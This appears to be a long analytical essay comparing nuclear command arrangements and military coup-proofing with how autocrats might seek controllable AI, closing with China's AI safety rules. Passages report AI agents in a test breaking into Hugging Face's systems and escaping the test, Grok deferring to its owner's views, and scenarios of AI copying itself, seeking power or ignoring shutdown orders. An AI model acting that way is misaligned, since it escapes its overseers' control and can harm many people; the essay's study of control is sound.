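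Company owners may want AI that reflects their own opinions. In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering controversial questions. xAI said that the model had reasoned that it should align itself with the company, and changed its instructions. Musk has defended Grok more generally by saying that rival models are politically biased and that he wants his to seek the truth. A model whose answers depend on one man's opinions is a step towards personal obedience, although consulting an owner's opinions is very different from obeying his orders, and xAI's explanation suggests that nobody planned the behaviour. Outsiders discovered it only because the product was on public sale.

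The clearest dispute over who decides what AI may do came in early 2026, when the US defence department insisted on being able to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In February, Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that might serve a foreign enemy. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

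The department said that it did not intend to use AI in either of the ways Anthropic feared, and that the law already limited what it could do. It argued that a private company should not be able to veto military decisions, especially during an operation. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Anthropic replied that its models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement. It also said that the law had not kept up with AI, which can take scattered data that the government may legally buy and combine it into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A supplier can normally refuse a contract if it dislikes the terms, and the government could have bought from another company without punishing Anthropic.

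The department accepted that the law would limit its use of the models, so it was not asking for personally obedient AI. But its own officials would decide what was lawful, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues want the AI to refuse illegal orders. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's announcement. It let the department use its models for all lawful purposes, but said its contract and technical safeguards would still prevent their use for mass domestic surveillance or for directing autonomous weapons.

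## What control of nuclear weapons shows

Governments and their armed forces have disagreed about who should be able to use nuclear weapons ever since they acquired them. Every nuclear state wants its weapons to be powerful but always under its control, which makes nuclear weapons the closest precedent for controllable AI. Both dictators and elected leaders have had to decide how much military readiness to give up for that control.

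### Always and never

A nuclear weapon should always work when the government orders its use and never go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma. Positive control is assurance that a weapon will work when ordered, and negative control is assurance that nobody will use it without proper authority.

Improving one kind of control often weakens the other. Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, gives the example of a state that keeps its weapons in pieces. No officer can fire one on his own, but the state needs longer to prepare them, and an enemy might destroy them first. The greatest threat to positive control is decapitation, a strike that kills the leaders or cuts their communications so that nobody can order retaliation. Negative control can fail through an accident, a disobedient officer, or a loyal officer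 who is about to be overrun, cannot reach his superiors, and decides to fire while he still can.

Under assertive command, political leaders control both the weapons and the decision to use them. Under delegative command, officers have working weapons and can fire them without further help from the leadership. Arceneaux points out that soldiers have to launch the weapons, so every government must hand them over at some point, but governments differ in when they do it. He adds a middle category, conditional command, for governments that hold the weapons tightly in peacetime but release them early in a crisis.

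In *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (1992), Feaver predicted that governments that distrust their officers would keep tighter central control, and that governments that fear a sudden attack would delegate more. He reasoned from general principles because reliable data on the newer nuclear states were scarce. Many dictators have both fears, so under his theory they have reasons both to centralize control and to delegate it.

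Arceneaux's theory combines domestic and foreign threats. He expects a regime that fears only its domestic enemies to keep hold of its weapons until late in a crisis. He expects a regime that fears only a stronger neighbour to give them to its officers in peacetime. A regime that fears both should choose conditional command. If a regime fears neither, the outcome depends on how independent its armed forces are.

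He gives three reasons why a threatened regime centralises control. Centralising keeps power and resources away from rivals, makes the weapons a symbol of the ruler's authority, and protects them from people who might steal or misuse them. Only the third reason has much to do with safety. A ruler could therefore guard his weapons closely for reasons that would lead him to want AI that obeys him personally rather than AI that is broadly safe.

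### Keeping warheads away from officers

Western studies of the early Soviet arsenal report that the KGB, the security service, had custody of nuclear warheads while the armed forces had the bombers and missiles. A general who wanted to use a warhead against a foreign enemy or the Kremlin would have needed help from a rival organisation whose job included watching him. Russian accounts give a larger role to the ministry that built the warheads and to a special directorate of the defence ministry, so it is unclear how long the KGB's custody lasted.

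The arrangement did not work at sea, where a submarine has to carry its warheads. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and was out of contact with Moscow. By some accounts, the captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Survivors disagreed about how close the captain came to firing.

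China went further than the Soviet Union and kept to the policy for longer. It has stored most of its warheads away from its missiles since the early years after its first nuclear test in 1964. Political commissars, who represent the Communist Party in the armed forces, oversee the storage sites and release warheads only on orders from the top leadership. The missile force answers directly to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The turmoil of the Cultural Revolution, when rival factions fought across the country, gave the leadership another reason to keep warheads under central control.

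For decades China had few missiles and stored their warheads separately, so a Soviet or American first strike might have destroyed most of the missiles before crews could fit the warheads. Chinese leaders accepted that danger rather than delegate control of the warheads. Of all the nuclear cases, this one best supports the claim that autocrats will accept military risk to keep control, although speed also mattered less to China because it had promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

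China may be becoming less willing to keep its warheads off its missiles. The New Indian Express' *First N-strike was the fear. Misreading is the new one* reports Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, of which up to 34 were deployed with operational forces. A year earlier it had deployed 24, according to El HuffPost's *Los expertos en geopolítica coinciden*. Chinese submarines now seem to patrol almost continuously with nuclear-capable missiles, and the Pentagon says China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos. If both estimates are right, most of those silo missiles have no warheads on them yet. China is also building early-warning satellites, which would let it launch its missiles before incoming ones arrived, but only if it kept warheads on them.

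Chen Xi, a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson, called the country's nuclear posture "stable, consistent and predictable", as Mahmud (2026) reports in *China defends nuclear policy amid scrutiny of arsenal expansion*. The share of China's warheads that are deployed supports him so far, since it rose only from 4% to about 5.5%. Figures in El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* imply about 49% for the United States and 41% for Russia. Russia is also an autocracy, so not all autocrats keep as small a share of their warheads deployed as China does.

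Pakistan keeps its warheads partly disassembled in peacetime, with the radioactive cores separate from the detonators. The prime minister formally chairs the National Command Authority, set up in 2000, but a military-led body called the Strategic Plans Division has the real power. Because its army is weaker than India's, Pakistan plans to assemble the weapons and pass them to field commanders early in a crisis. The weapons have code locks, but technical teams at the bases can probably bypass them.

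Pakistan kept control of its warheads but not of its knowledge of how to make them. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan, who led its uranium enrichment programme, sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea before his network was exposed in 2004. How much his superiors knew is still disputed. An AI model is more like these secrets than like a warhead, because a thief can copy a model without removing the original.

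### Locks that officers did not want

American officers resisted tighter control of nuclear weapons, and civilians imposed it over their objections. Members of a congressional committee who visited NATO bases in Europe in 1960 found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs, in one case guarded by a single American sentry. Scientists proposed electronic locks, later known as permissive action links, that would disable a weapon until someone entered a code. Military commanders objected that the locks might fail or cause delays in a war. President John F. Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons in Europe in June 1962.

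It is less clear how well the Air Force used the locks on its long-range missiles. Bruce Blair, a missile launch officer in the 1970s, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977, and that launch crews had to check that nobody had changed them. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code. Blair had first-hand knowledge and the Air Force had an obvious reason to deny the story, but no public document settles it. If he was right, commanders undid a safeguard without the knowledge of the civilians who had ordered it, because they cared more about being able to launch when ordered than about preventing unauthorized launches.

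Britain did not use electronic locks on its nuclear weapons. Until 1998 the Royal Air Force armed its nuclear bombs with a key like the ones for bicycle locks. In the 1960s the Royal Navy rejected codes for its missiles partly because they implied that senior officers might disobey orders. The crew of a British missile submarine can still fire without a code from London. Each new prime minister writes the submarine's commander a letter, kept in a safe on board, with instructions for what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

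The table shows when eight countries give officers the ability to use nuclear weapons. It leaves out the United States and Russia, whose practices have varied by weapon and period. The entries are specialists' best judgements from limited public information, and those for Israel and North Korea are especially uncertain.

| Country | Government | When officers gain the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Democracy | Peacetime |
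| France (Cold War) | Democracy | Peacetime |
| India | Democracy | Late in a crisis |
| Israel | Democracy | Late in a crisis |
| China | Party autocracy | Late in a crisis |
| South Africa (1979–1991) | White minority rule | Late in a crisis |
| Pakistan | Elections, with a dominant army | Early in a crisis |
| North Korea | Personalist autocracy | Early in a crisis |

Two of the four democracies hand the weapons to the military in peacetime, and none of the other four governments does. This fits Feaver's prediction, but eight countries are too few to show much. India and Israel are as strict as China, and India's politicians did this by keeping generals out of nuclear decisions. Distrust of the military seems to explain strict control better than dictatorship does. France is an exception, because it delegated even though some of its generals had attempted a coup in 1961.

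### When the ruler fears he will die first

Saddam Hussein had spent years making sure that his army could not overthrow him, but in 1991 he gave some of its officers permission to fire missiles that Iraq had fitted with chemical and biological warheads before the Gulf War. Iraqi officials told United Nations inspectors in 1995 that missile commanders could fire them without further orders if a nuclear attack destroyed Baghdad. None did, but the American-led coalition was bombing Iraq's communications throughout the war, so a commander who lost touch with the capital might have wrongly concluded that the condition had been met.

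The Soviet Union took a more elaborate precaution with Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that entered service in 1985. Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could kill them within minutes. They could switch Perimeter on in a crisis, and it would monitor Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions and check its links to the military command. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority to retaliate passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast firing orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

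According to the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed people involved in the project, the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter but rejected it. Some of those people argued that Perimeter made war less likely, because a leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait to see whether a warning was false. The argument is reasonable, and it means that delegation doesn't always make a crisis more dangerous. But it depends on reliable sensors and on the good judgement of a few people in a bunker, who would be frightened.

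North Korea announced its arrangement publicly. A 2013 law reserved the final order to use nuclear weapons for the supreme commander, Kim Jong Un. A new law in September 2022 added that if an enemy attack endangers the nuclear command system, a strike must follow "automatically and immediately", as translated in IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?* Outsiders don't know whether a machine would launch the strike or officers would do so under standing orders.

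According to Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, a revised constitution in March 2026 went further by letting Kim delegate the use of nuclear weapons to the nuclear force command, whose members he appoints. North Korea published the full text in November (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*). Bulin thinks the change was probably a response to two events earlier in the year. In January, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In February, Israel, with American support, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and about 40 senior military figures. Neither event can explain the 2022 law, but North Korea had feared an attack on its leadership long before then.

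Kim's threat could be a bluff, because it helps protect him as long as his enemies believe it. The Iraqi and Soviet cases are better evidence that rulers actually loosen control, because an arrangement can't deter enemies who don't know about it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and inspectors learned the full extent of Saddam's delegation only after the war.

Suppose that a ruler in a crisis has a 10% chance of dying in a decapitation strike if he alone can order retaliation. Delegating to his commanders would cut this to 4%, because the enemy would expect them to retaliate, but it would add a 2% chance that he dies because one of them misuses a weapon. Delegation therefore lowers his total risk from 10% to about 6%. In peacetime, when the risk of a strike is only 1% and delegation would cut it to 0.4%, the same 2% chance of misuse would raise his total risk to about 2.4%. He therefore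 keeps sole control until a crisis begins, as Arceneaux's theory predicts.

The ruler delegates because he fears death, and this makes him safer but other people less safe. If a decapitation strike would have prevented any retaliation, there was almost no chance under central control that his forces would use nuclear weapons. After he delegates, the chance is about 6%. As in the earlier example of a ruler facing a coup, having more to lose would not change his decision.

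Elected leaders have also delegated for this reason. In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower secretly gave some American commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. But if an American president is killed, the vice-president takes over, and the law names further successors. A dictator who has prevented anyone from becoming strong enough to replace him has made himself a more tempting target, so he has more reason than a president to arrange retaliation that doesn't depend on his being alive.

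China is an exception to this pattern. For decades it faced the danger of a strike that would kill its leaders, yet it did not delegate authority to use nuclear weapons. A party with several senior leaders may fear losing one of them less than a personalist ruler fears his own death. In general, autocrats guard hard against unauthorised use by their own officers, but some loosen that control when they fear that an enemy will kill them first.

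In *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (2023), Arceneaux argues that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis raises the risk of a nuclear war that nobody intended. An enemy may mistake defensive preparations for the start of an attack, and leaders give up control just as mistakes become most likely.

### Accidents and who hears about them

No country is known to have had an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion. Counting these explosions therefore can't show which kind of government is better at preventing them, and near misses are the next best evidence.

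Most of the known near misses are American. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps needed to explode, and a single switch probably kept it from detonating. In 2007 an Air Force crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without realising that the warheads were real, and for about 36 hours nobody noticed they were missing.

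India had a similar failure in March 2022, when it accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. It admitted the mistake two days later and then dismissed three air force officers. India's strict political control of its nuclear warheads did not prevent a crew from making an error with a conventional missile.

The Soviet Union hid its accidents for as long as it could. A tank of nuclear waste exploded near Kyshtym in the Urals in 1957 and contaminated a large area, but the government did not acknowledge it until 1989. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The public first heard about the incident in the 1990s. Petrov said that his superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in his logbook, which would have done little to encourage other officers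 to report faults.

China and North Korea have disclosed almost nothing comparable. China may in fact have had fewer accidents than the United States, because it kept warheads in storage tunnels while the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock for much of the 1960s. The United States stopped those flights after a bomber crashed in Greenland in 1968. The long list of American accidents therefore reflects both more openness and more risk-taking, and there is no good way to tell how much each contributed.

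A ruler can control who fires his weapons and still be careless about accidents. In a test in October 1966, China fired a missile carrying a live nuclear warhead hundreds of kilometres across its own territory. Nobody could have launched it without the leadership's approval, but a fault in the missile might have killed many people along its path. The United States carried out a similar test in 1962, firing a missile from a submarine over the Pacific.

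### What carries over to AI

The nuclear cases are most useful for predicting how a ruler would treat AI that other people might turn against him. He would probably divide access among rival services, require several people to approve important orders, and keep the most powerful systems away from ambitious generals. Autocrats have long taken seriously the kind of danger posed by a stolen password or a disloyal engineer.

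But all these measures are meant to stop people. A warhead can't escape from storage or persuade a guard to release it, whereas the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's computers found their own way out of a test. A ruler could have perfect control over who gives orders to a system like that and still be unable to stop it. Petrov's false alarm is a closer parallel, because a person had to recognise that the machine was wrong. However, the Soviet system wasn't pursuing a goal and couldn't hide its error from him.

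Nuclear weapons also differ from AI in how much a government must give up for control. An electronic lock is cheap compared with the weapon it protects, and it doesn't make the explosion any smaller. In the rule for comparing incentives, *c* is therefore close to zero, so even a leader with little to lose should want a lock. This makes a decision to install locks weak evidence of whether he would accept a much weaker AI system in return for better control. China's separate storage of warheads is better evidence because it reduced the country's readiness. But a warhead in a tunnel still deters enemies who believe that China could get it ready in time, whereas an AI system that is switched off does no work. A government that took an equivalent step with AI would therefore give up far more.

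Fear of decapitation could also make a ruler want AI that is hard to stop. A foreign hacker or a plotter in the palace could use an off switch against him, so he might have the system ignore shutdown orders while he is under attack, or keep running if he dies. Each precaution against his enemies would also remove a way of stopping the system if the system itself went wrong.

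## Coup-proofing and the price rulers pay for loyalty

Armies are better evidence than nuclear locks of how much a ruler would give up for control. Many rulers have weakened their armed forces so that officers could not overthrow them, a practice known as coup-proofing. The fighting strength they gave up is the closest historical equivalent to a safety tax on AI.

### How rulers coup-proof an army

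*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) examines how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves from coups. Plotters in Arab states attempted 55 coups between 1949 and 1980, and half succeeded. Syria alone had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad then ruled Syria until he died in 2000, and Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq from 1979 until the American invasion of 2003, although both had lost wars.

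Both gave the posts that mattered most in a coup to relatives and members of their own communities. Saddam's tribe made up about 0.1% of Iraq's population, which left few candidates for each command. Talmadge (2016) argues in *Different Threats, Different Militaries* that rulers who fear coups often also hold back officers who have proved themselves in combat, because a commander whose troops admire him could lead them against the government.

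A ruler can also build a second army to deter the first. Saudi Arabia placed large units of its National Guard between the capital and the regular army, which it based near the borders. In Iraq and Syria, the second army also got the best weapons. Egypt and Syria both received several hundred new Soviet tanks shortly before they attacked Israel in 1973. Egypt gave its tanks to brigades that led the offensive, but Syria gave them to units further back, including the president's guards, so its frontline divisions attacked without them. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, adds that parallel forces take resources from the regular army and make coordination harder. Iraq's chief of staff said he did not know that the Republican Guard, Saddam's second army, was invading Kuwait in 1990.

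Overlapping security services watch the army and one another. Iraq's rulers created more of them after the regime's only security chief nearly overthrew it in 1973. Talmadge points out that officers could plot a coup while sharing battlefield reports, so rulers who fear a coup restrict contact between units. In a war, those units may then fail to warn or support each other.

Rulers who fear a coup also limit military exercises, especially near the capital, because an exercise gives officers an excuse to move armed units into position to seize power. Soldiers then attempt difficult operations for the first time in combat. Commanders have to ask headquarters about even minor decisions, and by the time they get an answer the enemy may have moved.

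Quinlivan and Talmadge disagree about whether coup-proofing rulers want skilled officers. Quinlivan thinks they do, because a skilled officer knows how much force he would need to beat the ruler's second army. He would have to recruit more units and plan in more detail, which would make the security services more likely to discover the plot. Talmadge thinks rulers see military skill as a threat and hinder its development. They may be describing different kinds of skill, since a ruler can send officers to a good staff college and still stop them from training together with their troops.

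### What it costs in war

Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, conclude that the more a government coup-proofs relative to its opponent, the worse its army fights. They argue that coup-proofing damages soldiers' leadership, initiative and ability to coordinate different units. The comparison with the opponent matters because two rulers who have both weakened their armies may fight each other to a standstill.

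In *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, Narang and Talmadge used a new data set and found that regimes that coup-proof are substantially less likely to win wars between states, even after controlling for regime type and material strength. Such statistics can't fully rule out the possibility that rulers coup-proof most where the army would fight badly anyway, for example because ethnic or political quarrels divide its officers.

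Comparing units within one army helps with this problem. Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015), like her doctoral thesis, *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (2011), compares North with South Vietnam and Iran with Iraq. The two Vietnams had similar populations and levels of economic development, and neither was a democracy. South Vietnam's leaders promoted officers for loyalty and restricted training, and most of their units fought badly. But they treated the army's 1st Division much better, and it fought about as well as the North Vietnamese at Hue in 1968, in Laos in 1971 and against the Easter Offensive of 1972.

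The 1st Division drew on the same society as the rest of the army and faced the same enemy, so its record is good evidence that the restrictions caused much of the other units' poor performance. But in 1975, when South Vietnam collapsed, the division fought no better than the theory would predict for an ordinary unit.

North Vietnam's leaders interfered in their army as much as South Vietnam's leaders did in theirs, but they did so to make it fight better. Firm political control therefore doesn't have to weaken an army. Most of the damage comes from measures that stop capable people from working together.

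### Saddam's war with Iran

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980 with an army that Saddam had organised to protect himself. An Iraqi general quoted in *When Strongmen Invade, They Bring Their Pathologies With Them* (Bharadvaj and Woods, 2022) recalled that nine divisions advanced along nine roads, with no main line of attack. Parts of the air force thought they were preparing for an exercise until hours before the invasion, so their aircraft carried the wrong fuel loads and weapons. Saddam's orders even set the size of individual trenches.

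The army reached the city of Khorramshahr within days but could not take it. Saddam had to give the Republican Guard, then a single brigade whose main job was to stop coups, a hurried course in urban fighting and send it in. Even then, he sent one of its units back to protect the capital.

Saddam Hussein was also slow to call up soldiers during the Iran-Iraq War. Modern War Institute's *Not Just Desert Storm and the Yom Kippur War* reports that, from a yearly cohort of about 135,000 men, Iraq conscripted about 30,000 (22%) a year until 1985 and about 70,000 (52%) a year after that. He probably wanted to avoid public discontent as well as coups, but the figures give some idea of how much manpower he was willing to leave unused during a major war.

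Iran had driven the Iraqis back by mid-1982 and then invaded Iraq. Years of stalemate followed, and in 1986 Iran captured the Faw peninsula. Around that time, Saddam changed how he ran the Republican Guard. According to Talmadge's thesis, he moved close to the practices of effective armies, which promote officers on merit, train realistically, let field commanders make decisions and encourage units to share information. He kept the old restrictions on the rest of the army. The Guard grew to 28 brigades, far too many to fill from his home region, and took in college students and competent officers from other units.

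In the first half of 1988, Iraq recovered almost all the territory it had lost over the previous five years, and Iran accepted a ceasefire in August. Saddam still kept control. He remained closely involved in military decisions, and part of the Republican Guard stayed near Baghdad. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, attributes Iraq's improved performance to Saddam coming to fear Iran more than his own officers.

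Bharadvaj and Woods give more credit to foreign support than to better soldiers. Iraq also used chemical weapons, and the United States gave it some tactical intelligence. These advantages don't easily explain why the Guard improved so much more than other Iraqi units, which had the same allies. But the Guard had taken some of the best men from those units, so part of its success came from moving talent around rather than from loosening restrictions.

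In 1988 Iran accepted essentially the terms that Iraq had offered in 1982. At least 105,000 Iraqis had died in the war, and Saddam was still in power. The losses from coup-proofing therefore overstate how much a ruler will give up himself, since other people bore most of them. A ruler who accepted weaker AI to protect his position might likewise pass much of the loss on to soldiers with poorer equipment or citizens with lower incomes. In the rule for comparing incentives, *c* includes only the part of the loss that he would feel.

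### Cheaper ways to buy loyalty

Dan Reiter, a political scientist, argued in 2020 that rulers can avoid much of the trade-off by choosing coup-proofing methods that do less harm to fighting ability. One obvious method is to pay for loyalty, since a well-paid officer can still be competent. Saudi Arabia and Iraq, for example, used oil revenue to reward the groups they relied on.

Rulers may also protect themselves from coups by moving officials between posts. Baturo and Olar (2026), in *Reshuffles or Dismissals?*, studied autocratic cabinets from 1967 to 2020 and found that in a typical year a ruler dismisses about one in seven top officials and moves about one in seven to other posts. Rulers who relied on reshuffles lasted longer, while dismissals shortened their time in office, though Baturo and Olar acknowledge that their data can't prove that reshuffles caused the longer survival. In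 Belarus, Alexander Lukashenko found other posts, including ambassadorships and the management of state companies, for seven of the eight men who headed the security police between 1994 and 2020. These men had no time to build a following, but they still had something to lose if he fell.

Coup-proofing may also protect rulers less than they hope. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, argues that it gives rulers more time in office but leaves the underlying risk of a coup high. Talmadge cites Erica De Bruin's finding that rival forces make coups less likely to succeed but do not make attempts less likely. Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds that an army can betray a ruler by not defending him against an uprising. A second army may not prevent such a betrayal.

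Elected leaders also coup-proof when they fear their officers. Nouri al-Maliki, Iraq's prime minister from 2006 to 2014, divided and politicised the security forces, which then fought poorly against the jihadist group ISIS. Hamilton College's *De Bruin Publishes Article on Coup Prevention in Iraq* describes De Bruin's argument that this was rational, because a coup would have had much more serious consequences for him personally than poor military performance. How much military effectiveness a leader will give up for loyalty seems to depend more on how likely a coup is than on whether the leader was elected.

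### Treating AI systems like officers

A ruler who applied coup-proofing methods to AI might commission two systems from rival teams and have each watch the other. He would pay for two systems but catch more faults, as long as they didn't share a model. However, a guard can also become a threat. In 1984, while Hafez al-Asad was recovering from an illness, his brother Rifaat moved the largest force protecting Damascus into the city, and backed down only after a standoff with other guard units and a meeting with the president. Saddam Hussein later created a Special Republican Guard, partly to protect himself from the regular Republican Guard. Any system powerful enough to stop a dangerous AI system would also need supervision.

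Dividing access, as rulers have done with nuclear warheads, guards only against people. Restricting an AI system's autonomy is more useful, because a system that needs approval before every important step can do less harm whether a traitor has taken it over or it has developed a fault. The restriction would reduce effectiveness more than it did for Iraqi commanders, because an AI system that can act in seconds loses far more by waiting an hour for approval.

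The parallel is most misleading on slower deployment. Iraq and Syria gave new weapons to the forces around the ruler first and delayed them for ordinary troops. A ruler who did the same with AI would use his newest system in his bodyguard and secret police before anyone had used it elsewhere. A cautious developer would instead try a new system first where its failure would matter least.

Coup-proofing would do the most harm to testing. Engineers who test an AI system have to look for ways around its safeguards, tell other teams what they find and report failures to their superiors. A ruler who fears his own engineers has a reason to discourage all of this. Even reshuffles, which do little harm among ministers, would weaken testing, because an engineer who has spent two years learning how a particular model fails can't pass on all of that knowledge to a successor.

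Rulers who have weakened their armies to prevent coups may also want powerful AI more than other leaders do. *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* argues that such rulers compensate when they face foreign threats by forming alliances or seeking chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Advanced military AI could serve the same purpose, and unlike a larger army, it would not require more officers. Because their armies are already weak, these rulers would find it harder to accept weak AI as well.

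### When a foreign enemy presses

Saddam loosened his restrictions on the army when Iran became a greater danger than a coup. Stalin, who had purged the Soviet officer corps before the German invasion of 1941, also moved towards more effective practices once Germany threatened to destroy his regime. Both changed course late, after terrible losses. Talmadge argues that rulers are so reluctant because a coup can succeed in hours and leaves them no second chance, whereas a war usually gives a government time to adapt. A sudden AI takeover would resemble a coup in this respect. A ruler who believed one was possible might cling to his restrictions on AI as stubbornly as Saddam did to those on his army. This is probably the best argument from coup-proofing that autocrats have stronger incentives than democracies or companies to keep AI controllable.

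But relaxing restrictions during a war is less dangerous with officers than it would be with AI. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, found that the risk of a coup falls during long wars between states. They argue that such wars close off many of the ways plotters organise. War does not make an AI system less likely to escape control, and if anything, it would leave engineers less time to check the system.

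The table uses invented figures to illustrate the difference. It shows a ruler's yearly chance of losing power to his officers or an AI system, plus his chance of losing it through defeat abroad. It treats all of these outcomes as equally bad for him.

| Situation | With restrictions | Without restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Officers, peacetime | 4% coup + 4% defeat = 8% | 10% coup + 2% defeat = 12% |
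| Officers, long war | 2% coup + 25% defeat = 27% | 5% coup + 15% defeat = 20% |
| AI, peacetime | 3% loss of control + 3% defeat = 6% | 5% loss of control + 2% defeat = 7% |
| AI, long war | 3% loss of control + 20% defeat = 23% | 5% loss of control + 15% defeat = 20% |

A ruler should keep the restrictions on both officers and AI in peacetime and drop them in a long war. Dropping them for officers raises the chance of a coup only from 4% to 5%, because the war makes plotting harder. Dropping them for AI raises the chance of a loss of control from 3% to 5%. An AI arms race might affect him as a war would if he believed that falling behind would lead to defeat.

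We should therefore expect autocrats to sacrifice a lot for AI that their subordinates can't turn against them, and to keep doing so while those subordinates are their main worry. The way they treat their armies gives much less reason to expect them to make sacrifices for AI that is safe for other people, or to keep making them when a foreign rival seems to be ahead. Autocrats who rule through a party may sacrifice less for either kind of AI. Talmadge expects single-party states to face little danger of coups, and thinks this may be why China's army could fight well in Korea in 1950 and against India in 1962.

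### What democracies and companies have paid

Most established democracies have hardly needed to coup-proof, since their officers accept orders from elected civilians. Pilster and Böhmelt (2012), in *Do Democracies Engage Less in Coup-Proofing?*, examine this difference as a possible reason why democracies do better in wars. An elected government that has never weakened its army for the sake of control may therefore care about control just as much as Saddam did, because its officers already obey it.

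Democracies have paid large sums for safety of a different kind. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors within months and closed the last three in 2023, although nuclear power had supplied more than a fifth of its electricity. The United States grounded the Boeing 737 Max for 20 months after two crashes killed 346 people. The grounding and its consequences cost Boeing about $20 billion.

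No leader's survival depended on these decisions, which protected ordinary people. But in both cases everyone could already see the danger. The AI companies' pauses in training in 2026 followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Saddam, by contrast, accepted a weaker army for years to prevent a coup that might never have come. Neither elected governments nor companies have yet given up as much to prevent an AI disaster that hasn't happened.

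## What China's leadership says and requires

China is the only autocracy with companies near the frontier of AI, so its record is the most direct test of whether autocrats do more than others to keep AI controllable. Since 2024, Chinese officials have warned more and more explicitly about losing control of AI, but the binding rules for Chinese companies still deal mostly with the content AI generates for the public.

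### From chatbots to runaway AI

China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to companies that offer AI services of this kind to the public in China. The central requirement is that output must "reflect core socialist values and not contain content that subverts state power" (quoted in The Strategist, *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion*, 2024). A company whose service could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithms.

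The government was willing to make companies wait for its 2023 rules. Companies held back chatbots for months while officials finished drafting the rules, according to Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), and released several major products once they were in force. But Beijing was mainly protecting its political control. The rules also don't cover models that a company has built but not yet offered to the public. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. If a Chinese company's agents had done the same, the company would have broken laws against hacking, but the 2023 rules would not have required it to contain the agents beforehand.

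The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator, develops technical standards through a committee called TC260. On 9 September 2024, the committee published the *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*, which lists risks and suggests countermeasures. According to The Straits Times, it contained China's first explicit loss-of-control scenario. The framework does not rule out that a future AI would obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

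In April 2025 the Politburo, the two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party, held its first study session on AI since 2018. The official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), is mostly about getting ahead in AI. Xi said China must achieve "superiority" in AI, master advanced chips and apply the technology throughout industry. He also spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, Zheng Nanning, the professor who lectured the Politburo that day, warned at a Shanghai conference three months later that AI able to improve itself could escape control. The official summary doesn't include the content of his lecture, so it is unclear whether he gave the Politburo the same warning.

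TC260 expanded its framework in September 2025, as Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment describe in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). The new version covered nearly 30 risks, including job losses, terrorists using AI to learn how to make biological or nuclear weapons, and criminals retraining open models. To guard against a loss of control, TC260 recommended that humans keep the final decision at critical stages and that developers build in "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. It also proposed grading each system by how intelligent it is, what it does and how widely people use it, and applying stricter measures to riskier systems.

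In January 2026, Xi himself warned the Politburo about losing control of future technologies in general. In July, in his Shanghai speech published as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), he called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" of AI. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, calls this his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. CBS News dated a similar warning to June, so he may have raised it slightly earlier, or CBS may have misdated the speech.

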